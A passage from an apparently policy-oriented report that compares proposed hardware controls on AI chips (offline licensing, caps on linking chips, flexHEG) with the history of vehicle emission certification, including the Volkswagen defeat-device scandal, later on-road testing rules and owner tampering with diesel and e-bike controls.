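Offline licensing, which works like a prepaid meter, would apply a similar condition to a chip. A regulator or manufacturer holds a secret signing key, and each chip stores a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. A licence is a short signed message that names one chip and allows it a fixed number of operations or period of use. The owner can load each new licence from a file, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

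Suppose a regulator grants 10<sup>21</sup> operations per chip to a data centre of H100s that achieve 40% of their rated speed. Each chip does about 3.96 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so its allowance lasts

10<sup>21</sup> / (3.96 × 10<sup>14</sup>) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law, if the regulator kept renewing the chips' licences.

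| Chips | Total operations on one allowance each | Allowances per chip to reach 10<sup>26</sup> | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 100 | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.3 | 3 months |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1 | 29 days |

If an owner had 30,000 chips, the regulator could grant each chip three allowances and refuse the fourth, holding the total to 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. With 100,000 chips, one allowance each would already total 10<sup>26</sup>. The regulator would therefore have to know how many chips an owner has and give smaller allowances to larger clusters. A simple count also doesn't distinguish one large training run from many small jobs, and a data centre that only answers users' questions would use up its licences just as quickly.

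Licences look more useful for export control. If a smuggler diverted one of these chips and could not get a new licence, the chip would stop working after about a month of normal use, even if no inspector found it. A location check only gives an understaffed agency another lead. Renewal could also be withheld from an owner who refuses a legally required inspection (CNAS, 2024).

Offline licensing may also be the quickest of these controls to introduce. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) sets out a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. It estimates that existing chips could support licensing within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. One relevant feature is secure boot, which lets a device run only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne caution in *Technical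 Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that secure boot does not fully withstand physical attacks. As of late 2026, no rule requires anyone to use the 2024 design.

### Limits on linking chips

A cap on how many chips can work together would need no renewals. If a regulator capped groups at 256 H100s, one group would take about 31 years to do 10<sup>26</sup> operations on the same assumptions, though it could do 10<sup>24</sup> in under four months.

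The cap relies on the fact that training requires heavy traffic between chips. For a model with 70 billion adjustable values, stored in two bytes each, one set of updates is 140 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 0.16 seconds over an H100's 900-gigabyte-per-second links, but 14 seconds over a 10-gigabyte-per-second connection. A training run needs many thousands of these exchanges. Answering users' questions requires far less communication outside the group, so that service could continue almost unchanged.

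*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets and slower connections among the conditions BIS could attach to exports. It warns that some mechanisms may need years of research to implement securely, and it recommends staggered deadlines. Nvidia already sells cabinets that connect 72 chips at very high speed, so manufacturers know how to build a group. They have less experience of stopping an owner who wants to connect one group to another. The adjustable version that O'Gara and colleagues describe would again need the signing key, since somebody has to authorise each change.

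### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, often shortened to flexHEG, would let the rule change after sale. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) presents it as a way for rival countries to verify an agreement on AI without trusting one another's hardware. Petrie and Aarne worked out the engineering options for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

The design has two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors what the accelerator does and checks it against signed rules, such as a limit on the total operations in a training run across many chips. A secure enclosure surrounds the hardware and detects intrusion. The design would be open source, so that each country could check it for hidden surveillance or control. In the version that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock, the guarantee processor sits on the data path into and out of the accelerator, so it doesn't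 have to rely on activity data reported by the accelerator.

If a company only wants to show what its chips did last month, an enclosure that reveals tampering is enough, because a broken enclosure would expose a false report. A promise about what the chips will do next year needs stronger protection, because the owner might break the promise openly and accept the blame. To prevent this, the enclosure must respond to tampering by permanently disabling the accelerator before anyone can bypass the rule or extract the secret keys.

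A new rule takes effect only if enough of the agreed parties sign it. If five governments each held one key and any change needed four signatures, no government could change the rule alone. If one lost its key, the other four could still update the rule.

FlexHEG is the least mature of the three approaches. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne listed both the enclosure and the processor as future research. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated that hardware built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. The estimate allows one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the changeover would finish between about 2030 and 2034. Parts added to existing accelerators could arrive sooner, but might be easier for an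 owner to detach from the chip.

### A convicted driver and an ordinary buyer

In the interlock studies, a court or licensing agency oversaw known offenders for 5 to 36 months. A chip licence would bind every buyer, including those who had broken no rule, for as long as the chip worked. The US law on impaired-driving technology is a closer match in this respect because it covers all new cars. Interlock users also get permission to drive in return, and a government could offer chip buyers a similar bargain by allowing exports of licensed chips to places where it would refuse ordinary ones.

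The driver's monthly visit to a service centre is harder to reproduce for chips. Elder and colleagues consider this supervision essential and warn that programmes may work less well if they grow without more staff. Chip licence renewals could replace the visit, with each request including a signed report of recent use. But a regulator who received only that report would depend on the chip's own record, whereas a technician at a service centre can look at the car.

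The signing key has no real counterpart in an interlock. A sober driver with a working device can start the car without anyone's approval. The holder of a chip key could stop an owner who had followed every rule from using the chip, perhaps during a trade dispute, and foreign customers would consider that before buying. A leaked key could also undermine the control on every chip that relied on it, whereas a faulty interlock affects one car. Shared control of the kind Petrie and Aarne propose would reduce the risk of such misuse by a key holder, but only if the governments concerned agreed on who should hold the keys.

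Above all, experience with interlocks suggests that whether buyers accept a licensed chip will depend on their alternatives. Offenders accepted the interlock much more often when the alternative was house arrest. A company that could not otherwise buy advanced chips might accept licensed ones, but a company that could buy unrestricted chips from another country, or already owned thousands of older ones, would have much less reason to.

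## Certification and the diesel emissions scandal

Drivers and truck owners have reasons to defeat an interlock or a speed limiter, but the company that makes the device usually has none. A carmaker, however, may want to weaken its own emission controls, because they cost it money and can make the car less attractive to buyers. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised official emissions tests, and regulators had certified all of those models.

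### How a carmaker got its certificate

No company may sell a new car model in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to a statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed to with the Justice Department in 2017, an application had to include the results of the official tests, a detailed description of the engine and its emission controls, and a justification for every "auxiliary emission control device".

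An auxiliary emission control device is any element of the design, usually software, that senses a condition such as temperature, speed or gear and turns an emission control up, down or off in response. These devices are common and often legitimate, since an engine may need different settings for a cold start. Under US law, such a device counts as a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet. The law makes exceptions for conditions that the official test largely covers, for preventing damage or accidents, and for starting the engine.

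The manufacturer usually ran the tests itself, on cars it had prepared. In the main American city test, a car on rollers follows a published pattern of speeds for about 31 minutes, covering 17.8 km at an average of 34 km/h (Contag, Li and colleagues, *How They Did It*, 2017). Publishing the pattern lets any laboratory repeat the test and holds competitors to the same one. The EPA repeated some tests in its own laboratory, and California's Air Resources Board (CARB) reviewed the cars separately, but both relied on the same published patterns.

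European certification gave manufacturers more freedom. A company could choose which national authority to apply to, and it paid the technical service that ran or witnessed the tests. One country's approval was valid throughout the EU. Until 2016, European rules did not require carmakers to describe each auxiliary function in detail.

### A limit that Volkswagen could not meet

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) irritate the lungs and help form smog. American limits on them were much stricter than European ones, as the table shows.

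| Standard for diesel cars | Applied to new models from | NOx limit (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 4 | 2005 | 250 |
| Euro 5 | 2009 | 180 |
| Euro 6 | 2014 | 80 |
| US Tier 2, at the level Volkswagen certified to | 2004, fully by 2007 | 43 |

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a new 2-litre diesel engine for the American market, where the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx) was about a sixth of Europe's. Every method of reducing NOx has a drawback. Returning some exhaust gas to the engine produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, although the company had to make it last 120,000. Spraying urea into the exhaust works better, but the car has to carry the fluid. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, made its 3-litre cars use less urea on the road than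 in the emissions test. This let Audi avoid fitting a larger tank, which would have shrunk the boot, and let drivers go longer between services.

According to the statement of facts, supervisors at Volkswagen realised that they could not design a diesel that both met the American limit and attracted enough customers. Employees working under them instead created software that recognised the driving patterns of the official tests. The software let the emission controls work fully during a test but weakened them on the road, where NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the US standard.

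In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues in an email that the function was pure test-cheating and that they could not use it in the American cars. Other engineers took their concerns to the head of engine development that autumn. At a meeting in November he decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

In 2012 parts were failing in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping some cars in test mode on the road. Volkswagen had not built the exhaust system to run for long with its emission controls fully on. Two supervisors told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain this. In 2013 one of the supervisors approved a function that distinguished tests from ordinary driving more precisely. Volkswagen installed it in new cars and, through software updates during maintenance, in cars it had already sold. It told regulators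 and customers that the update improved the cars.

### Eighteen months of false explanations

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road with portable instruments. The ICCT, which also tracked the gap between laboratory and road CO2, had commissioned the work expecting American diesels to be clean, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

The researchers tested two Volkswagens and a BMW. The Volkswagens did well on the rollers, but on the road they emitted up to about 40 times the American NOx limit, or some 1,700 milligrams per kilometre. That is more than nine times the looser Euro 5 limit. The BMW mostly stayed within the American limit on the road, so neither diesel engines in general nor the measurement method explained the Volkswagens' high emissions.

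Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and formed a task force to answer regulators' questions. An internal presentation in April explained the fines per vehicle that the company could face. Supervisors decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In October employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues had caused the difference. Volkswagen then recalled about half a million cars for a software fix, but CARB tested repaired cars in 2015 and still found high emissions.

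The regulators made progress once they threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that continued the concealment for the next day's meeting with the California Air Resources Board (CARB). An employee ignored the instructions and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on test rollers and on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September. On 18 September, the EPA issued a public notice of violation covering four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

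Even then the company did not reveal everything. Audi had assured CARB in March 2015 that its 3-litre engines did not have the same problem, and CARB approved the 2016 models the next day. When the EPA accused Volkswagen over those engines in November, the company publicly denied it, but Audi conceded the point less than three weeks later.

The regulators therefore had good evidence of excess emissions for about eighteen months before they learned the cause. British police had a similar difficulty when they caught a speeding truck on radar but nobody could find how its owner had altered the limiter. The EPA and CARB had an advantage because Volkswagen needed new certificates every year, and they could refuse one without first proving how the software worked.

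### Penalties and convictions

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in the United States and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. It had already agreed to a $15 billion settlement with environmental authorities and car owners, as the Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017) reports. Together these come to about $33,000 for each of the roughly 585,000 affected cars in the country, though much of the money went to buying cars back. Ara's *Four former Volkswagen executives sentenced in Germany for Dieselgate* (2025) puts the total cost to the company at more than $33 billion. Over half of that came from the United States, which had about 5% of the affected cars.

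By March 2017, US prosecutors had charged seven Volkswagen employees. Two went to prison in the US, one for seven years. In May 2025, almost ten years after Volkswagen's admission, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers of fraud (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). The former head of diesel development received four and a half years, the head of drivetrain electronics received two years and seven months, and the other two received suspended sentences (Euronews, 2025, *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal*).

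As Volkswagen prepared to confess, about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees tried to limit the evidence by deleting thousands of documents, many of which the company later recovered. Investigators of a chip designer would also depend on internal records, because a test can show that a device misbehaves but seldom who decided to make it do so.

### Why certification missed it

Volkswagen's test cars ran the same kind of software as the cars in the showroom. The software changed how the cars ran when it detected a test, and every official check used a test that Volkswagen knew in advance. The EPA could therefore have tested a hundred more cars on the same rollers without discovering the cheating.

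American rules already required manufacturers to test some customers' vehicles after sale, but those tests mostly used the standard laboratory driving patterns. Sampling vehicles in use would not have caught Volkswagen unless someone had also changed the test conditions.

The list of auxiliary functions was meant to cover what testing could not, but the EPA had no practical way to find functions that a manufacturer left off. Volkswagen's staff described their emission controls to officials in detail but omitted the software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them.

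Regulators also had a warning in 1998, when seven makers of truck engines agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over software that weakened emission controls on the highway. The settlement led to on-road requirements for heavy trucks, and West Virginia University developed portable measuring equipment as part of the follow-up. But regulators did not extend on-road testing to cars, and an outside group with no enforcement role tried it instead.

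### What the engine code contained

Contag and colleagues later wrote a program that looked for the defeat device by searching the code of engine computers for comparisons between a car's movements and a known test pattern. The program successfully analysed 924 versions of Volkswagen Group engine software from an eight-year period and found a potential defeat device in 406, or 44%. In 333 of these, at least one test pattern was active. Each analysis took less than two minutes on average, far less than a laboratory test.

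The 44% is a share of software versions, so it is a poor estimate of the share of cars. The collection also wasn't random, since the researchers got it from car-tuning enthusiasts and an official portal for repair shops. The program could find only devices that worked like Volkswagen's, so it would have missed the different kind that the researchers identified by hand in the Fiat 500X.

Volkswagen and Fiat bought their engine computers from Bosch, a parts supplier that wrote the software and let each carmaker adjust it by setting values. Contag and colleagues found no sign that the carmakers wrote any of the code, and strong evidence that Bosch created both defeat devices and the carmakers enabled them. In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for failing to supervise its staff properly. A certificate that covers only the finished product may therefore leave out the company that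 wrote the relevant code. AI servers also combine parts and firmware from several companies.

One of the researchers, Kirill Levchenko, concluded that "Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore", referring to tests on rollers (UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*). He is right that a fixed test is not enough on its own, but the road tests caught Volkswagen without anyone reading its code. Code inspection therefore looks more useful for explaining a suspicious result than for replacing measurement.

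### Software closed to outsiders

In the United States, examining that code without permission carried a legal risk. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted software, and manufacturers argued that this covered the software in a car. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In the 2015 round, EFF, a digital-rights group, asked for exemptions so that owners could repair or modify vehicle software and researchers could study its safety and security. General Motors, John Deere and several trade associations opposed the repair exemption (Federal Register, 2015).

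The EPA opposed the exemptions too. A U.S. Copyright Office list dates its letter to 17 July 2015, two months before the agency publicly accused Volkswagen. The EPA feared that exemptions would "slow or reverse gains made under the Clean Air Act", as quoted in Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office That Copyright Should Stop*. Owners often modify software to get more power or better fuel economy, and the changes can increase emissions. According to the Copyright Office, the telecommunications agency NTIA favoured broad exemptions, while the Department of Transportation had substantial reservations.

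After the scandal broke, EFF argued that the law had shielded Volkswagen's code from watchdogs and that the EPA was undermining its own ability to find violations. The Librarian granted exemptions in October 2015 and has renewed them since. Courthouse News reported that the original exemptions would not begin for a year and would last three years.

Nobody can know whether clearer legal protection would have helped researchers find the defeat device earlier. They would have had to suspect something first, and Contag and colleagues relied on leaked technical documents to understand the code. But the EPA's reasoning had a clear weakness, because the software lock meant to stop owners from removing emission controls also protected a manufacturer that had already weakened them. Owners do remove these controls, so the concern was real. A narrower rule would have let qualified researchers examine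 the code while keeping it illegal to sell or drive a modified vehicle that pollutes more.

### Other manufacturers

Volkswagen was an extreme case but not the only one. US authorities reached large settlements with four other companies over diesel emissions.

| Company | Settlement | Vehicles or engines | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler | 2019 (civil) and 2022 (criminal) | 100,000 pickups and SUVs | $800 million, then $300 million |
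| Daimler | 2020 | 250,000 cars and vans | $1.5 billion with the authorities, $700 million with owners |
| Cummins | 2024 | 630,000 pickups with alleged defeat devices, 330,000 with undeclared functions | $2 billion |
| Hino (Toyota group) | 2025 | More than 100,000 truck engines | $1.6 billion |

Fiat Chrysler's U.S. subsidiary and Hino pleaded guilty to criminal charges. Daimler and Cummins settled civil claims without admitting wrongdoing. Cummins, which makes engines for Ram pickups, was also one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlement, so a large penalty does not always prevent a second case.

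Hino's fraud was simpler than Volkswagen's, because the company just submitted false test data, including results from tests it had altered or never properly carried out. An independent laboratory repeating those tests would have had a good chance of finding the problem, but it would have passed the Volkswagens. A certification system needs both independent testing and variation in the test, because each catches a kind of cheating that the other can miss.

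### Europe's argument over temperature

Most of the European dispute has concerned software that adjusts emissions controls according to air temperature. Many diesel cars returned less exhaust gas to the engine when the air was cold or hot. Manufacturers said this prevented deposits and damage. Critics pointed out that the official test took place in a warm laboratory, at temperatures where the controls worked fully.

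EU law defines a defeat device in almost the same words as US law, with a similar exception for protecting the engine against damage or accident. In December 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this exception does not cover measures that only slow the ageing or clogging of an engine. In July 2022 it held that software that kept exhaust recirculation fully active only between 15 and 33 °C was a defeat device. It also held that the exception could not justify such software if it had to reduce recirculation for most of the year in normal European driving. In at least one of the 2022 cases, the software came from an update that Volkswagen had issued to remove its original defeat device and that the German authority had approved.

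In March 2023 the court added that buyers must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer.

The English High Court took a different view in July 2026, in a case brought by about 1.6 million claimants against Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan, Peugeot-Citroën and other manufacturers. The summary of the High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) says a defeat device must sense some feature of the official test and have the purpose of making the controls work better during it. Proof that the controls worked less well outside the test was not enough. Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026) reports that the judge declined to follow one of the 2022 European rulings, which she thought rested on flawed legal reasoning and a factual error by the court that had referred the case.

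The judge dismissed every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, counts prohibited devices in three of the 20 sample vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns. Mercedes had removed its device through an update in December 2015. Under a broader definition of a prohibited device, she would have found more, including some in cars from each lead manufacturer, but most of the allegations would still have failed.

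The claimants can still ask the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal, which the judge refused in October (Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers*, 2026). She did decide that buyers can in principle sue over a prohibited device. At the damages stage, Mercedes argued that it owed customers nothing because they had lost nothing (Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*). Volkswagen, which settled its earlier English litigation in 2022, was not part of this trial (The Global Legal Post's *High Court finds largely for manufacturers in ‘behemoth’ diesel emissions litigation*).

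Much of the disagreement comes from a gap in the law. Both sides in the English case accepted that these cars, built between 2012 and 2017, did not have to meet the numerical limits outside the official test. The ban on defeat devices was therefore the only rule that tied performance in the test to emissions on the road. The European court read the ban broadly, which keeps the limits meaningful but puts the legality of many ordinary engine settings in doubt. The English reading protects honest engineering, but it allows a manufacturer to comply while its cars pollute heavily in winter.

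A better rule would have set an emissions limit for normal driving and specified how far a car could exceed the laboratory value. Courts could then have applied a number, with less need to infer what an engineer intended. Similarly, a law that requires a location check on chips should specify how often the check must work in customers' data centres and within what margin of error, so that a regulator can show a failure without proving that anyone meant to deceive.

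### Testing on the road

The EU has since adopted such a limit for cars. From September 2017, new models have also had to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments. The route and traffic vary, so the manufacturer cannot know the exact pattern of speeds in advance. At first a car could emit 2.1 times the Euro 6 limit on the road (168 mg/km for a diesel). The EU reduced the multiple to 1.43 (114 mg/km) from 2020 and later to 1.1.

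In 2014 the ICCT collected road measurements from 15 modern diesel cars and found average NOx emissions of about seven times the Euro 6 limit. Independent roadside measurements have since found that diesels approved under the on-road test are far cleaner than the models just before them. Some of that change would have happened anyway, as urea systems became cheaper and cities threatened to ban older diesels. But manufacturers had been able to meet Euro 6 in the laboratory for years without making their cars clean on the road, so the new test probably caused much of the improvement.

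On-road testing still excludes extreme temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a car may emit more in those conditions. The new test also did not fix the emissions of the millions of older diesels already on the road.

The EU also strengthened checks on vehicles after sale. Accredited independent laboratories can now test cars in use. Since September 2020, each country has also had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there in the previous year, and at least a fifth of these checks must cover emissions. A country with 2.8 million new registrations would have to check 70 vehicles, 14 of them for emissions.

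Fourteen cars sounds like very few, but it may be enough to find a dishonest manufacturer. All cars of one model run much the same software, so a single well-designed road test can expose a defeat device in hundreds of thousands of them. Tampering by owners is harder to catch this way. If 5% of owners had disabled their emission controls, a random sample of 14 cars would contain at least one of them with a probability of only

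1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup> ≈ 51%.

The same 2020 rules let the European Commission run its own tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. National authorities can also demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms.

Euro 7, a regulation the EU adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring on-board sensors and software to track a car's emissions throughout its life and report when they are too high. It keeps the Euro 6 NOx limits for cars, and applies to new models from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. The monitoring could cover far more driving than any test programme, but there is no evidence yet of how well it works, since the first deadline passed only days ago. The manufacturer will also supply the monitoring software, so authorities will have to keep checking its readings against independent instruments.

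### Who would test a chip's controls?

No law yet requires an outside laboratory to test a location check or licensing function on an AI chip. The 2026 US rule on chip exports to China does require an outside laboratory to confirm a chip's performance before shipment, which would catch false figures like Hino's. That test would not show whether a control keeps working after the chip reaches its buyer.

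A chip designer profits from sales that a good control might prevent. There is no evidence that Nvidia or any other company has built a deceptive control. But in 2014 Volkswagen's managers knew about the possible fines and continued to conceal the software, so a regulator should not rely on the threat of penalties alone.

A manufacturer's temptation to cheat also depends on the control. Volkswagen cheated because full emission controls made its cars more expensive or less durable for every customer. A location check barely affects honest customers, so a chip designer has less reason to weaken it. A cap on links between chips or a run licence would make the product worse for many legitimate buyers, especially if a foreign competitor sold chips without such controls. These controls would therefore need stricter independent testing.

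A chip regulator could borrow several practices from the vehicle testing reforms that followed the diesel scandal. Its testers could buy chips through ordinary distributors instead of accepting samples from the manufacturer. At roughly $30,000 each, 20 chips would cost $600,000, a trivial sum compared with the value of the chip trade. Testers could also vary the tests without notice, and check chips in working data centres as well as in the laboratory. A small sample should be enough to check the manufacturer's design, because chips of one model run much the same firmware. Finding owners who tamper with individual chips would take many more inspections.

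Fleet Intelligence can already confirm remotely that Nvidia's newest chips are running genuine firmware, a check that the Volkswagens lacked. If an independent laboratory had approved that firmware, an inspector could use a similar check to confirm that chips abroad were still running it. Without the laboratory's review, the check would show only that the firmware was Nvidia's. The Volkswagens would have passed such a check, because the software that cheated on emissions tests was Volkswagen's own.

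Regulators would also have to approve updates, since Volkswagen refined its defeat device through updates installed during routine maintenance. Chip designers sometimes need to fix security holes within days, so regulators could allow urgent updates immediately and review the code afterwards.

### Independent operators and open designs

CSET's proposal for an independent operator of location servers would take some of these decisions away from the seller. The operator's independence also depends on who chooses and pays it. Volkswagen's plea agreement is a partial model. It required the company to accept an outside monitor for three years. Volkswagen proposed three candidates, but the Justice Department chose among them and could reject them all. The monitor had broad access to documents, staff and facilities, and Volkswagen agreed not to employ the monitor or the monitor's firm for at least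 two years afterwards. An operator of chip checks could work under similar rules, funded by a fee on every chip so that no single company could withdraw the money.

The case for opening the design to everyone is that outsiders sometimes check things that officials do not, as West Virginia University did. Openness matters even more for foreign buyers. A data-centre operator in Malaysia or the Gulf may worry that an American control contains hidden surveillance or a way to switch the chips off, and a confidential review by an American laboratory would do little to reassure the operator. This is partly why flexHEG's designers want it to be open source.

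Chip companies can reasonably reply that their firmware contains trade secrets that are very valuable to competitors, including the Chinese companies that export rules are meant to hold back. They can also argue that published code would help attackers find weaknesses, and that any new remote control is itself a weakness. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors.

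Reber's objection is strongest against controls that let someone outside disable a chip. It is weaker against a location check that only answers a challenge, although added code can always contain mistakes. A designer could limit secrecy by publishing the small part of the firmware that carries out the control and keeping the rest private. An approved laboratory could examine the private part under a confidentiality agreement, as laboratories already do for tachographs. The laboratory would have to check how the two parts interact, because even a faultless published part could depend on unpublished code that behaves differently.

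Confidential review and unannounced tests of chips in use would probably be enough for American export enforcement, because the US government mainly has to satisfy itself. An agreement between rival governments would need much more openness, since each would want its own engineers to inspect the design and confirm that the chips in the other country's data centres matched it.

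## Tampering by owners and the trade that serves it

Many owners of American diesel pickups have knowingly paid for parts and software that remove their trucks' emission controls, whereas Volkswagen's customers mostly did not know that their diesels polluted far more on the road than in the official test. The EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners removed the controls from about 557,000 pickups between 2009 and 2019.

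### What owners gain

The EPA says some owners tamper with the controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, while others want more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck.

Tampering saves a haulage firm only a modest amount on urea solution. A European long-distance truck that covers 120,000 km a year might burn 36,000 litres of diesel and use about 1,800 litres of the solution, which would cost €1,080 at €0.60 a litre. Breakdowns probably matter more, because a single repair can cost more than a year's supply of the solution and a truck in the workshop earns nothing.

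But breakdowns can't explain all of the tampering. About half of the American pickups were no more than three years old when their owners had the controls removed, and many were presumably still under warranty. These ages are approximate, because the EPA worked them out from sales dates and the model years that each product fitted, but they suggest that many buyers wanted a faster or more fuel-efficient truck and had no broken part to replace.

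Riders of mopeds and electric bikes tamper mainly for speed. In the EU, an ordinary e-bike's motor must stop helping at 25 km/h. A 10 km trip takes 24 minutes at that speed and 15 minutes at 40 km/h, so a commuter who rides both ways saves 18 minutes a day by going faster.

### Counting the altered pickups

The EPA could not inspect a random sample of pickups, so it counted sales of tampering products. Its investigators had collected records from 26 companies over about five years of civil cases. They looked for products that let a truck run with its emission controls completely removed or disabled, and counted one truck for each product sold. This is reasonable because the developers usually restricted each product to one vehicle at a time, in effect using a licence check to stop customers from sharing the illegal software.

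Some records came from distributors that handled only part of a product's sales. In those cases the EPA assumed that the distributor had a 25%, 50% or 75% share, depending on how many others offered the product, and scaled up its sales to estimate the total. If a distributor with an assumed share of 25% had sold 1,000 units, the estimate would be 4,000 trucks. The EPA confirmed 352,109 trucks directly from the records, and scaling up brought the total to 557,478, so more than a third of the total is extrapolated.

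The larger figure equals about 15% of the 3.8 million comparable diesel pickups registered in 2016 from model year 2003 or later, and the confirmed figure equals about 9%. The EPA warned that it was not estimating how common tampering was nationally. It had no sales data for 12 of the 57 product lines it knew of, and it left out trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware working. But some buyers may never have used the product, and some altered trucks had probably been scrapped. The omissions look larger than this overcount, so the true share may well be above 15%. According to the emissions news site DieselNet (2020), this was apparently the first attempt in any country to quantify tampering with vehicle emission systems.

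In tests on rollers, trucks without their emissions controls emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx and 15 to 40 times as much soot and other particles. The EPA expected the altered trucks to emit 570,000 extra tons of NOx over the rest of their lives. Trucks built with urea systems, the newest and cleanest kind, made up 37% of the altered trucks but accounted for 58% of the extra NOx, so each removal does more damage as factory controls improve.

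The invoices also show that sales were highest, relative to the number of trucks, in North Dakota and Idaho, where there was about one sale for every four diesel pickups from 2003 or later. But sellers had customers in all 50 states and about 83% of counties, so a crackdown in a few places would have missed most buyers.

### Trucks, mopeds and e-bikes in Europe

European figures for trucks come mainly from roadside checks, which have a different bias. Between August and November 2017, Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency checked 3,735 trucks for devices that disable emission controls and found them in 293, or 7.8%. Its examiners are more likely to stop trucks from operators with poor records, so the rate among all trucks was probably lower, although a quick inspection can miss a well-hidden device.

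Researchers in Germany and Denmark have instead driven behind trucks and measured their exhaust. This method can sample ordinary traffic without the drivers' cooperation. But a broken part or a cold engine can cause a high reading, just as tampering can, so someone still has to stop the truck and inspect it.

The MAIDS study examined 921 motorcycle and moped crashes in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain in 1999 and 2000. Its investigators saw signs of tuning on about 18% of the mopeds. The share among all mopeds could be lower, if riders who tune their mopeds also ride more dangerously, or higher, because inspection by eye misses some changes.

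The EU had already tried to prevent tuning through design. A 1997 directive required manufacturers to make mopeds harder to modify and to mark important parts so inspectors could recognise replacements. The crashes studied in MAIDS happened too soon after the rules took effect to show whether the rules worked. They probably made some modifications harder, but they did not end tuning. Dutch police still use portable roller benches to measure how fast a suspect moped or e-bike can go.

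E-bikes get less official scrutiny before sale. An ordinary e-bike, with a motor of up to 250 watts, needs no type approval in the EU. Instead, the manufacturer declares that the bike meets the rules, and the European standard for e-bikes includes an anti-tampering requirement. In most countries the bikes have no number plates, so a speed camera can't identify the owner.

An officer can use a roller bench to show that a bike is too fast without finding out how it was altered, much as an officer can use radar on a truck. Because the police choose bikes that look or sound suspicious, the share that fail is a poor estimate of the share of all e-bikes that would fail.

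### A few developers and many sellers

In the American trade in defeat devices, a few companies develop the software and many more sell or install the products. Removing a diesel's emission controls almost always requires new engine software, and the EPA identified only 32 companies that developed it. Other firms made the replacement hardware. Distributors sold to one another and to online dealers, and local shops often installed the products.

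A single developer could therefore affect many trucks. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Trump Issues More Diesel Emissions Pardons* that the owner of Power Performance Enterprises, a Louisiana company, said the company had tuned more than 175,000 vehicles. That is nearly a third of the EPA's estimate for the whole country, although its total may include vehicles outside the EPA's definition.

This structure helps investigators, because one developer's sales records can reveal thousands of altered vehicles. But the EPA found that parts of the industry worked secretively and kept much of their business out of their records. Small dealers are also easy to replace, since an online shop needs little more than a website and a supplier.

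### The 2020–2023 initiative

The Clean Air Act forbids removing emission controls. It also forbids making, selling or installing parts whose principal effect is to defeat them, but the government has to show that the seller knew or should have known the parts would be used this way. In 2020 the maximum civil penalty was $48,192 for each act of tampering by a manufacturer or dealer, and $4,819 for each act by an individual or for each defeat device.

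The EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority from 2020 through 2023. According to its *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, it completed 172 civil cases in those four years, with $55.5 million in penalties. It also completed 17 criminal cases, with $5.6 million in penalties and a total of 54 months in prison, an average of about three months per case.

These penalties were small per device. The EPA (2023), replying to a report by its inspector general that it thought had overlooked its achievements, counted more than 130 resolved cases, 539,000 violations and $49.5 million in civil penalties for the first three years. That is about $92 per violation, under 2% of the maximum for a defeat device.

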